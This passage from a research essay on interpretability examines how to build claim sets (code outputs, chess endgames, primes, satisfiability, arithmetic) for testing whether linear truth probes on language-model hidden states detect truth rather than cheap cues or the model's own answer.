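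Results for gpt-oss were better. In the language it was trained on, the probe had a within-problem AUROC of 0.77, so it did detect something about the individual programs. In other languages, the AUROC fell to 0.61, and the probe lost most of its advantage over chance.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, found a similar effect in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Using only the problem description, a probe on the model's hidden state predicted whether its first attempt would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881 over 444 tasks. Predicting from the description's length gave 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length. The hidden state evidently contains a good forecast of the model's success, which is different from a judgement about whether a particular program is correct.

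The same problem could easily affect claims about program outputs. A model's own wrong answers make plausible false claims, but they would come mostly from programs that are difficult for the model, so a probe could do well by recognising difficult programs. Making a true and a false claim about each program and comparing their scores would address this. Matched pairs of products with the same factors already allow this comparison.

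Some evidence suggests that probes can pass a stricter comparison of this kind. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to programs, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and checked which versions still passed the tests. They used DiffuCoder-7B, a model that writes code by repeatedly revising partly masked text. Their probe separated passing from failing versions of the same programs with an AUROC of 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they report. The result still makes it unlikely that the probe responds only to coding style.

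Comparing answers to the same question also helps when building a probe. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice science question from that of the right answer, then averaged these differences over 50 questions. The resulting direction picked the right answer 66.5% of the time for Gemma-2-2B. A direction built by comparing the right answer with no answer did so only 27.6% of the time, apparently because it mostly represented whether an answer was present.

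The code probes were trained on programs labelled by tests, so they don't show whether a probe trained on sentences about cities would rank programs correctly, which is the transfer the argument depends on.

### Who wins a chess position

An endgame tablebase lists the exact result, with best play, of chess positions with few pieces. A program builds the table by marking every checkmate, then working backwards to mark the positions from which a player can force one, until it finds no more. The remaining positions are draws.

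Chess tablebases now cover more than 400 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Some of the wins take over 500 moves, so people cannot realistically judge them by eye. A claim should state whether it applies the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

Solved games also offer exact results, but "solved" can mean different things. A program can work out the result of any position in Connect Four. For checkers, researchers have proved that the starting position is a draw, but the proof doesn't give the value of every position a player might reach. Unremarkable positions make better claims than the starting position, because the starting position's result is widely published and a model can repeat it without any analysis, as with the Pythagorean triples theorem.

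Chess engines can evaluate positions with any number of pieces, but their scores are usually estimates based on looking ahead a limited number of moves. An engine may give White a large advantage in a position where Black can force a draw. If a researcher labelled "White wins" as true whenever the score passed some threshold, some of the labels would be wrong. The errors would probably favour simple probes, because an engine's estimate depends partly on how many pieces each side has.

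Material count is the main cheap cue in chess. Players often count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one. The side with more points usually wins, so a probe could rank many claims correctly by adding up the pieces. Here are four positions in which White is always exactly one pawn ahead:

| White pieces | Black pieces | Player to move | Result with best play |
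|---|---|---|---|
| King e5, pawn e4 | King e7 | White | Draw |
| King e5, pawn e4 | King e7 | Black | White wins |
| King h1, pawn a4 | King f4 | White | White wins |
| King h1, pawn a4 | King f4 | Black | Draw |

In the upper two rows, the player to move must give way. If Black is to move, the white king can advance and clear a path for the pawn. In the lower two, the black king is chasing the pawn and catches it only if Black moves first. Neither the material nor the player to move predicts the result across all four rows.

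Any experienced player can judge these positions, so they aren't suitable for a real test. A program could search a tablebase for similar sets of positions with six or seven pieces.

Perfect matching isn't always possible, and then it helps to measure how much the cheap cues explain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what some chosen simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

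$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose material count alone predicts wins with an AUROC of 0.80, which sets the floor, and a probe scores 0.85. The ceiling is 1.0, because the position determines the result. The probe has recovered 0.05 of a possible 0.20, or a quarter. Without the floor, 0.85 would look like strong evidence that the model can work out who wins.

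Garg applied this idea to four well-known lines of probing research, including work on truth and on Othello boards. Some of the claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.

### From a readable board to a true sentence

Much more probing research has studied what a board looks like than who is winning. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello without access to the rules or a board. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, probes could recover the full board from the model's hidden states. When the researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than the real one, which is good evidence that it uses the information.

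Those first probes were nonlinear, and a powerful enough probe might compute the board itself. Linear probes had done poorly with the labels "black", "white" and "empty". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that they work if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means a piece that belongs to the player whose turn it is.

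Some simple algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let $s$ be 1 if the piece is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The colour is then

$$c = s \cdot t$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add $s$ and $t$ with any weights, but it can't multiply them. The hidden state may therefore contain everything needed to determine the colour without containing it in a form that a linear probe can use.

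A model might represent "the player to move wins" along one direction but have no direction for "White wins". A researcher who tests only the second wording could wrongly conclude that the model hasn't computed the result.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends these findings to other models. It covers seven language models trained on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports up to 99% accuracy in linking their features to the board without supervision.

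In chess, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) used a linear probe for each of the 64 squares, with 13 possible labels (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour). Chess probes don't seem to succeed merely because many squares keep their original contents for much of a game. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that excluding empty squares and the initial arrangement lowered a linear probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.99 to 0.98. It also notes that chess probes, like those for Othello, need the labels "mine" and "yours".

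A board position that a probe can read from a chess model doesn't always affect the model's moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and had a program play legal moves designed to provoke illegal replies. Every model made at least one illegal move. In one attack, the program chose the moves after which the board probe was most inaccurate. In all twelve models trained on random games, this attack caused fewer illegal moves than choosing legal moves at random did. It should have caused many if the models relied on the board that the probe reads.

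Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states their probes extract play no causal role in most of these models. Their probes read the last layer, where the model's move is almost determined, so the result may not apply to board states in the middle layers. The result does show that accurate probes and successful edits are separate pieces of evidence.

A truth probe needs a hidden state computed after the model reads a claim, but the models in these experiments process only lists of moves. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) includes a test that is fairly close to a question. It gives the model the moves of a game, followed by only the starting square of the next move, for example f1. If the model continues with a square that the bishop on f1 could never reach, it has probably lost track of the piece. But the test examines the model's output instead of its hidden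 states, and the answer is a move. Burns had already worried that game knowledge might remain unconnected to language.

Chess probes also have 64 × 13 = 832 separate sets of weights. To test the sentence "A black bishop stands on c5", a researcher could check whether the probe for c5 gives "black bishop", but then the researcher is the one comparing the sentence with the board. A truth probe can succeed only if the model itself makes that comparison and records the outcome in the same way for every square and piece. "White wins" requires even more, because a model could track every piece perfectly without working out the result of best play.

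A general language model that can follow chess notation would allow a fairer test. The researcher could give the model the moves of a game, followed by a claim about which piece is on a square, and read the hidden state at the final full stop. A program can check the claim by replaying the moves. A false claim could place a piece on a square it has left, which would be a harder test than using a square it has never visited.

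Claims about single squares would also help explain a failure on harder claims. If a truth probe works on "A black bishop stands on c5" but scores 0.5 on "White wins", the model can evidently connect a board with a sentence. The probe would then be failing because the model either doesn't work out the result or doesn't record it in a form the probe can read.

### Prime numbers

Combinatorial claims are the least explored of these families. The studies of code and board games don't include any, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested a truth probe on claims about primes, logical formulas or graphs. Primality is a good first example of the difficulties in constructing such claims.

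Primes become rarer as numbers grow, roughly in proportion to $1/\ln n$, and about one in 27 twelve-digit numbers is prime. If a researcher chose twelve-digit numbers at random, "This number is prime" would nearly always be false.

Taking equal numbers of primes and random composites (numbers that aren't prime) fixes the imbalance but leaves a strong cue, because most composites have a small divisor. The table shows the AUROC of a checker that gives a low score to any twelve-digit number with a divisor on its list and the same high score to the rest.

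| Divisors that the checker tries | Composites that pass | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 38% | 0.81 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 24% | 0.88 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 20% | 0.90 |
| All primes below 100 | 9% | 0.96 |

The first row requires only the last digit, so a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.81 from a feature that even a very small model can compute.

To remove the cue, a program can multiply two six-digit primes. For example, 999,979 × 999,983 = 999,962,000,357. Someone who tried the primes in order would find the first factor on the 78,497th division. At one minute per division, the search would take more than 160 eight-hour days.

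This particular number is still a bad choice. It is exactly 4 less than the square of 999,981, so anyone who knows how to factor a difference of two squares can take it apart quickly:

$$999{,}981^2 - 2^2 = (999{,}981 - 2)(999{,}981 + 2)$$

The factors should therefore have the same length but not be close in value. The program can pair each product with the nearest prime that has the same last digit. Computers can label numbers of this size as prime or composite almost instantly, without finding their factors.

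Each number is either prime or composite, so a true and a false claim about primality can't share both the number and the wording. A researcher can instead use both "is prime" and "is composite" for every number. Each number and each wording then occurs equally often in true and false claims, as in the table of program outputs.

### Claims that are easier to prove than to refute

It is easier to confirm that a number is composite than that it is prime. Given a composite number's factors, a single multiplication proves the claim. Such a short, checkable proof is called a certificate. Primes have certificates too, but these require more number theory. For some other yes-or-no problems, only one of the two answers has a reliably short certificate.

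One of these is satisfiability, the question of whether some choice of yes-or-no values meets a list of conditions. For example, setting both a and b to yes meets the conditions "a or b", "a or not b" and "not a or b", and anyone can check this. If the condition "not a or not b" is added, no choice works, and showing this directly means ruling out all four combinations. With 100 variables, a successful choice is still only 100 values long, but showing directly that none exists means ruling out about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ combinations.

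A solver can often rule out most combinations in large groups and write a proof log that another program checks. The log may be enormous, as it was for the Pythagorean triples problem. A true claim that a formula can be satisfied may therefore have a one-line proof, while a false claim with the same wording about another formula may take a great deal of work to refute.

Graph colouring has the same asymmetry. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a valid colouring gives any two joined points different colours. A single valid colouring proves that a graph can be coloured with three colours, but proving that it can't requires ruling out every possible colouring with three colours.

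The length of the problem can reveal the answer in both cases, because more conditions make a formula harder to satisfy and more lines make a graph harder to colour. Large random formulas with three variables per condition change abruptly from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at about 4.27 conditions per variable. A researcher should give all the formulas the same number of variables and conditions, with a ratio close to 4.27, and use a solver to determine which can be satisfied.

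Choosing a solution first and then generating random conditions that it meets saves the solver's time, but it biases the conditions toward that solution. A condition with three parts has eight possible patterns of "not", and the solution fails only one of them. Each part agrees with the solution in four of the remaining seven, so a variable whose hidden value is yes appears without "not" about 57% of the time. A model could pick up this imbalance by counting. Graphs have an even simpler cue, because four points that are all joined to one another make a colouring with three colours impossible.

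Matching the formulas or graphs doesn't remove the asymmetry. Suppose a model sometimes finds a valid colouring but can never show that none exists, and a probe detects whether the model has found one. The probe would do better than chance on claims of the form "This graph can be coloured with three colours". It would appear to detect truth, although it responds only to whether the model has found a colouring.

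Reversing the wording exposes this. For "This graph cannot be coloured with three colours", the same probe would score false claims higher than true ones. If its AUROC was 0.8 with the first wording, it should be about 0.2 with the second, and an equal mixture of the two should give 0.5.

A low score on the reversed claims could also mean that the probe gets negation backwards, as the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues did. Before attributing the score to the asymmetry, a researcher should check that the probe correctly classifies ordinary sentences containing "cannot".

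A claim can also include a proposed solution, such as a colour for each point, followed by "This colouring is valid." The false version changes the colour of one point so that a single line joins two points of the same colour. True and false claims then take about the same effort to check. The disadvantage is that a patient person can also check them within a day, though not at a glance.

Claims about exact counts avoid both problems, at least for large graphs. In general, neither "This graph has exactly 1,284 valid colourings with three colours" nor its false counterpart has a short certificate. But counts have patterns as well. If every valid colouring uses all three colours, swapping the colours turns each colouring into five others, so the total must be a multiple of six. The false count should also be a multiple of six, such as 1,290.

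## Whether the model knows the answer

Even a perfect truth probe scores 0.5 when the model has no answers for it to detect, so a researcher needs a separate estimate of how many of the claims the model can correctly judge true or false. That estimate depends on what it means for a model to know an answer.

### Three senses of knowing

A model might know the product of 7,438 and 2,961 in any of these senses:

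- **Direct knowledge:** it gives the right answer in a single forward pass, with no working.
- **Worked knowledge:** it gives the right answer after written reasoning, or with a calculator or another tool.
- **Hidden knowledge:** its hidden states determine the answer, but it never outputs it.

A probe on the claim's final full stop can detect direct and hidden knowledge but not worked knowledge, because the model writes any reasoning after that point. A model that would find the right product by writing out the long multiplication may not represent it at all at the full stop. If the model wrote its working before the claim, the correct product would already be in the text, and the model could tell true claims from false ones by comparing two strings of digits.

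Researchers usually measure direct knowledge by asking the model for only the answer. This can still take more than one forward pass, as *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out, because a model needs one pass for every token it writes. If each digit is a token, 22,023,918 takes eight passes.

This matters less than it might seem for a truth probe, because the model also processes the stated result token by token. Given the same preceding text, a model that would write the correct product unaided has the same hidden states when reading the true equation as when writing it. If the equation is false, the hidden states are the same until the first wrong digit. Signs of the error can therefore first appear at that digit, and the model still has to carry that information to the full stop.

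To be useful, a definition of hidden knowledge must require that a simple probe can read the answer from the model's hidden states without calculating it. Those states nearly always contain the two factors, and the factors determine the product, so under a looser definition every model would trivially "know" every product it is shown.

### What models can compute without written working

Small open models add short numbers almost perfectly. Baeumel and colleagues measured accuracies of 98.5% to 100% on simple additions in four models. Longer numbers and multiplication are much harder.

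Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on 500 problems for each of nine tasks. They ran some of the models twice, once with little or no written reasoning and once with as much as the settings allowed. The table shows how often the answers were exactly right.

| Model | Multiplication, direct | Multiplication, with reasoning | Addition, direct | Addition, with reasoning |
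|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 64.4% | 92.0% |

GPT-5 wrote about 21 tokens per multiplication in the direct setting and about 8,700 in the worked setting. Of the three models, it had the best worked knowledge and the worst direct knowledge, so better reasoning doesn't necessarily give a probe more knowledge to detect.

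The direct figures probably overstate the models' ability. The problems used numbers with anywhere from a few significant digits to about 15, so 14.2% is an average over easy and hard cases, and accuracy on two random eight-digit factors is probably much lower. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but couldn't check this for the closed models, so they treat the closed models' results as upper bounds.

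Small models often fail to multiply even short numbers. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five of them with prompts that ended at the equals sign and allowed at most ten tokens for the answer. Gemma-4-E2B got 40% of products right when both factors had two digits, 2.6% when both had three, and 0.8% when one had three and the other four. Qwen3.5-2B did better on two three-digit factors, getting 26.5% right.

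The wrong answers were often close. Those from Qwen3.5-2B were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for guessing. The Gemma and Llama models didn't do this. A probe could use such partial knowledge if the false claims had tens digits of the wrong parity. The error of 1,980 recommended earlier for false products avoids this problem because it is a multiple of 20, which keeps the parity of the tens digit the same.

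Models also struggle with long chains of easy steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models were given a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99, and had to add up the numbers for several of the words. Without written reasoning, none of the models, including DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion), could handle more than six words at 80% accuracy. GPT-5 with reasoning could handle 2,176.

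*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) comes closest to measuring what a model can answer in a single pass, because its direct prompt produced about one token per question. On arithmetic expressions with several steps, LLaMA 3.1 8B was right 0.4% of the time with this prompt and 66% of the time with written reasoning. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 2% and 89%. Probe studies often use models of this size.

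### How ignorance dilutes the score

Suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the claims, directly or in its hidden states, and that a probe classifies those claims with accuracy $a$. On the remaining claims the probe can only guess, so its expected accuracy is

$$k \cdot a + (1 - k) \cdot 0.5 = 0.5 + k(a - 0.5)$$

The table shows the expected accuracy of a probe that is 95% accurate on what the model knows, and how many claims a researcher needs to distinguish that accuracy from guessing. The claim counts are for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

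| Share known ($k$) | Expected accuracy | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.725 | About 40 |
| 20% | 0.59 | About 240 |
| 10% | 0.545 | About 970 |
| 5% | 0.5225 | About 3,900 |
| 1% | 0.5045 | About 97,000 |

Halving $k$ roughly quadruples the number of claims the test needs. If Gemma-4-E2B knew only the 0.8% of three-by-four-digit products that it answers correctly, the test would need about 150,000 claims.

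A program can generate 150,000 claims in seconds, but a test that large would also pick up tiny flaws in the claims. An overlooked cue that gives away whether one claim in a hundred is true raises accuracy to 0.505, about as much as an excellent truth probe would in a model that knows 1% of the answers. The claims therefore have to be matched more closely when the model knows less.

The formula also works for matched pairs, with $k$ as the share of pairs the model knows and $a$ as the share of those that the probe ranks correctly. It doesn't work for an AUROC that compares every true claim with every false one. Suppose $k$ is 0.2 and the probe ranks the known claims perfectly. The AUROC is 0.68 if all the unknown claims score between the known true and known false claims, 0.60 if they score the same as the known true claims, and 0.52 if they score higher than all the known claims. The probe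 ranks 60% of matched pairs correctly in all three cases, so that measure is easier to interpret.

Direct accuracy is only a rough estimate of $k$. It is too high if a model can complete an equation but doesn't check a finished one, as Bertolazzi and colleagues found with small models, and too low if the model has knowledge that its answers don't show.

### Correct sums behind wrong answers

The best-known evidence for hidden knowledge concerns facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained a linear classifier on hidden states to tell right answers to factual questions from wrong ones. In some cases the classifier identified an answer that the model practically never gave in many attempts. These results may not carry over to arithmetic, because a model can store a fact during training and then fail to retrieve it, but it has to calculate an unfamiliar product on the spot. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome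 in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work by Cencerrado and colleagues that hints at this difference. They used the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and did better than chance on trivia but worse on mathematics.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, published in July 2025, tested probes on Gemma 2 2B as it added two three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000. The probes read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, and the probes had to predict only the first digit of the answer, the hundreds digit.

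The model got 3,329 of these 319,972 sums wrong, or about 1%, and all but one of those answers had the wrong hundreds digit. The researchers selected 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers, and used 70% of them to train two sets of probes. One set was trained to predict the digit the model was about to write, and the other to predict the correct digit.

Three types of probe reached more than 90% accuracy on both tasks in the last layers. One had a separate set of weights for each digit, as in the program-output studies. Another was a small neural network. The third projected the hidden state onto a plane and read the digit from the angle, like the hour on a ten-hour clock. A linear probe trained to predict the digit as a single number failed in every layer.

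If the model gets half of the test sums wrong, a probe with 90% accuracy must find the correct digit for at least 80% of those wrong sums. A probe can therefore often read the correct digit when the model is about to write a different one. The researchers could also predict whether the model's digit would be right, and most of their methods were more than 90% accurate. Without further training, these error detectors were still about 85% accurate on sums inside word problems.

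However, the experiment is limited evidence about hidden knowledge of long products, since it tests only the first digit of sums. An extension to numbers of up to five digits gave similar results, but it also tested only the first digit, which a rough estimate often gets right. Because the model answers about 99% of these sums correctly, hidden knowledge can raise $k$ by at most about one percentage point. Nobody has shown that it raises $k$ much in tasks where the model usually fails.

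The wrong answers may also have been near misses. On a sum such as 398 + 203, the hidden state might encode "about 600" without specifying whether the first digit is 5 or 6. A probe trained on a set in which half the answers are wrong, rather than 1%, could learn to correct a typical error. The researchers similarly think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result rather than recover a clean copy of it. When the model explained its steps in ordinary prose, the best probe for the correct digit was right only 69% of the time, compared with 87% for the best probe for the digit the model would write.

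Mehrafarin and Konstas looked for answers in a model's hidden states as it wrote out its reasoning. They copied these states, one at a time, into a direct run, in which the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the states from LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B led to the right answer, sometimes even when the written reasoning ended in a wrong one. For each question, they then averaged the successful states, subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones, and rotated the direct run's last hidden state to point in that direction. This raised LLaMA's average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%.

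The experiment doesn't show that the model had the answer before it wrote anything. The states came from written reasoning, and the researchers used the correct answer to decide which ones counted as successful, so the direction may have carried the answer into the direct run. Averaging the directions across a task's questions removed the benefit completely.

### Could the probe be doing the sum?

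A probe trained on sums might succeed without any hidden knowledge in the model. It could read the two numbers from the hidden state and learn to add them during its own training.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* argues that a probe that did the addition itself should work in any layer where the two numbers are readable. In layer 5 of 26, small neural networks could read each of the numbers' six digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes found the correct sum reliably only in the deep layers. The researchers conclude that the probes don't simply perform the addition themselves.

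This counts against a probe that adds equally well in every layer, but it isn't quite conclusive. The researchers used a separate network for each digit, whereas an adding probe would have to read all six digits at once. If the reading errors are independent, it would get all six right only about 78% of the time. That disadvantage is fairly small, because the first digit of a sum depends mostly on the two hundreds digits. More seriously, the middle layers may rearrange the numbers into a form that is easier to add. The probe could then do the last step itself, and its accuracy would also rise with depth.

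Addition is especially open to this objection. If a hidden state encoded the sizes of the two numbers along two directions, a weighted sum of its entries would give the total. The single-number linear probe failed, which suggests that the sizes weren't available in such a simple form, although 560 training sums are few for fitting more than 2,000 weights.

A better control would be to train the same kind of probe to predict a result that the model is unlikely to compute, such as the hundreds digit of a + 2b, where a and b are the two numbers. If the probe predicts a + b well but not a + 2b, the model must be supplying the sum. If it predicts both equally well, the probe is doing at least some of the arithmetic.

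The objection has little force against the test on unjudged claims. A probe trained on sentences about cities has fixed weights before it is tested on arithmetic, so it had no chance to learn to add, and a linear probe can't multiply whatever its training data.

### Random probes as a baseline

Untrained probes are sometimes a better standard than guessing for judging a trained probe. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, tested CCS probes that still had their random starting weights. He used datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, and followed the original CCS procedure of keeping whichever sign gave the better accuracy. The untrained probes did surprisingly well. Trained CCS probes did better than random weights could explain, but by less than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

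He also trained CCS repeatedly and required each new direction to be at right angles to all the previous ones. Over 20 rounds, average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. A high score on an easy dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the one direction that represents truth.

Random weights can do this well when true and false statements differ greatly. If the difference accounts for a share $f$ of all the variation between hidden states, and the rest is roughly bell-shaped, a typical random direction has an accuracy of about

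$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction captured 17% of the variation for simple city facts and 1% for one-step calculations. If nearly all of that came from the difference between true and false, a typical random probe would reach about 67% on the facts and 54% on the calculations.

On well-matched unjudged claims, random probes should therefore have AUROCs close to 0.5. If their AUROCs vary much more than chance would produce, true and false claims differ along many directions. With long products, the cause would more likely be a leftover cue than the model's knowledge. The trained probe should score well outside the range of the random ones.

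### Statements the model has no grounds to judge

An ordinary truth probe scores every statement between false and true, so it can't indicate that the model doesn't know the answer. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is poor. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) therefore add a third class, "neither", for statements where the model's support for the statement and its support for the negation both fall below a threshold.

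To get examples, they invented place names that exist neither in the real world nor in fiction, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They also invented names of medicines and diseases, as well as dictionary words, and mixed the resulting statements with ordinary true and false ones. They tested probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Their method, sAwMIL, trains three linear probes, each of which separates one class from the other two. Another step converts the three scores into probabilities. The method looks for the most informative tokens instead of relying on the last one, and in training it accepts only those in the part that completes the statement, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." Finally, conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. A set with two classes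 means that the method can't separate them for that statement.

This method did better than probes trained only on true and false statements, especially on topics outside the training data. The two-class probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. This weakens Burns's confidence test. If a probe can give a confident score to a statement about the invented Staakess, a score far from 0.5 on an unjudged product doesn't show that the model knows the product.

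Ideally, sAwMIL would label a claim about a product "true" or "false" when the model has worked out the product, and "neither" when it hasn't. The share of claims labeled "true" or "false" would then estimate $k$ without requiring the model to answer anything, and a researcher could report accuracy on those claims separately.

A probe trained on invented names probably wouldn't do this. It may have learned to recognise unfamiliar words, which a long product doesn't contain, so it would label products true or false whether or not the model knew them. Or it might react to any unfamiliar string and label every long product "neither", including the ones the model can compute. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves say that someone should check whether invented names are a good stand-in for things a model doesn't know. The conformal guarantee wouldn't help, since it holds only when new statements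 resemble the ones used to calibrate the method.

A researcher could test the "neither" class on equations of increasing length. If the model can add but can hardly multiply, the probe should classify eight-digit products as "neither" far more often than eight-digit sums. The share of equations classified as "neither" should also grow with the number of digits, at about the rate that the model's direct accuracy falls. If that share depends only on length, the probe is responding to how the equation looks.

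Looking at every token has a drawback for products. A false result such as 22,025,898 starts with the same four digits as the correct 22,023,918, so a probe that looks for a "true" signal on any token could find one there. Looking for a "false" signal on any token makes more sense, since a single wrong digit makes the claim false.

### A narrow window

A claim is useful only if the model can tell whether it is true and no human has recorded it. Hardly any multiplication claims meet both conditions for small models. There are 8.1 million products of a three-digit and a four-digit number. If a training corpus contained ten million random equations of this size, it would cover about 70% of them. Gemma-4-E2B fails on more than 99% of these products, so it loses the ability to multiply before the numbers are large enough for their products to count as unrecorded.

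Larger models do somewhat better, but outside researchers can read a model's hidden states only if its weights are public, and GPT-5's are not. DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen3 235B have public weights, and they gave the right product directly about a fifth of the time on a mixture of easy and hard problems. For factors so long that we can safely assume no one has recorded their product, $k$ may be only a few percent.

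Long additions look more promising. Random sums of two eight-digit numbers are as unlikely to be in the corpus as random products, because there are just as many pairs to choose from. DeepSeek v3.1 got about three quarters of its additions right without reasoning. With a $k$ of 0.7 and a probe that is 95% accurate on known claims, the expected accuracy is 0.815, and around 20 claims would distinguish the probe from guessing. Adding 990 to the correct sum gives a false result with the same last digit and the same remainders on division by 9 and 11. Sums of six numbers from a made-up word list would also work, since there are about 6 × 10¹³ ways to choose six numbers between −99 and 99.

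The drawback is that people can judge these claims easily. A person can add two eight-digit numbers in about half a minute, and checking the tens column alone would expose the error of 990. Such sums are unrecorded and perhaps unclear at a glance, but a probe that ranks them correctly may still follow what a person would conclude after a little arithmetic.

The best number length differs between models, so a researcher should first measure direct accuracy on separate problems of increasing length, then use the longest numbers for which $k$ is still large enough. Testing only claims that the model answers correctly would raise $k$ further, but on those claims the model's own answer always agrees with the truth.

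## Whether the probe reads truth or the model's own answer

Testing a probe only on claims that the model answers correctly brings $k$, the share of claims the model knows, close to 1. But a high score then no longer shows whether the probe reads the truth or the model's own answer.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 claims, half of them true, and the model judges 70% of them correctly. The counts below are invented.

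| Claims | Model answers "true" (before) | Model answers "false" (before) | Model answers "true" (after) | Model answers "false" (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 350 | 150 | 350 | 0 |
| False | 150 | 350 | 0 | 350 |

Before filtering, a probe that reads truth perfectly has an AUROC of 1.0, and a probe that reads only the model's answer has one of 0.70. After filtering, both score 1.0. On the 300 discarded claims, the truth probe would have scored 1.0 and the answer probe 0, so the filter removes exactly the claims that distinguish the two probes.

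Filtering the training data causes the same trouble, as a calculation by Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, makes clear. Write $\mu_{TT}$ for the average hidden state of true claims that the model calls true, $\mu_{TF}$ for true claims it calls false, $\mu_{FT}$ for false claims it calls true, and $\mu_{FF}$ for false claims it calls false. One direction then captures truth with the model's answer held fixed, and another captures the answer with truth held fixed:

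$$w_{\text{truth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{TT} - \mu_{FT}) + (\mu_{TF} - \mu_{FF})\right]$$

$$w_{\text{answer}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{TT} - \mu_{TF}) + (\mu_{FT} - \mu_{FF})\right]$$

The two directions sum to $\mu_{TT} - \mu_{FF}$. Filtering leaves only these two groups, so a probe built by subtracting their averages is the sum of both directions, and the filtered data can't show how much each contributes.

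### Disagreements that arise on their own

The obvious remedy is to test the probe only on claims the model gets wrong, but a low score on these is hard to interpret. Suppose the model forms a single internal estimate of whether each claim is true and outputs it, and the estimate is right on 700 claims and wrong on 300. A probe that reads this estimate perfectly is the best truth probe the model allows, yet among the 300 errors it ranks every false claim above every true one. A low score on the errors may therefore mean only that the model contains no better estimate. A score well above 0.5 would be good evidence of hidden knowledge, like the correct first digits that probes recovered when the model got sums wrong.

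Probes are often more accurate than the model's answers, which might suggest that such knowledge is common. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) investigated the reason in two very old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On school science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time and a linear probe 88.6%. On CREAK, a set of true and false assertions, the figures were 50.4% and 71.0%.

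Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the model by how confident each was. In some, the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was unsure. In others, the probe and the model were each better on different questions. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare, except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. They attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. When calibration is good, answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time.

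Calibration can raise a probe's accuracy without any hidden knowledge. Suppose a model gives the answer "true" a probability of 0.9 for every true statement and 0.7 for every false one. With a cut-off of 0.5, it calls everything true and is right half the time. A probe that has learned to put the cut-off at 0.8 is right every time, although the model's output probabilities already separated the two groups perfectly. The fair comparison is between the probe's AUROC and the AUROC of the model's output probability.

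Liu and colleagues also trained their probes on examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of question, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe was 1.7 points ahead on a third dataset. They used only one prompt per experiment and suspect that better prompts exist, particularly for CREAK.

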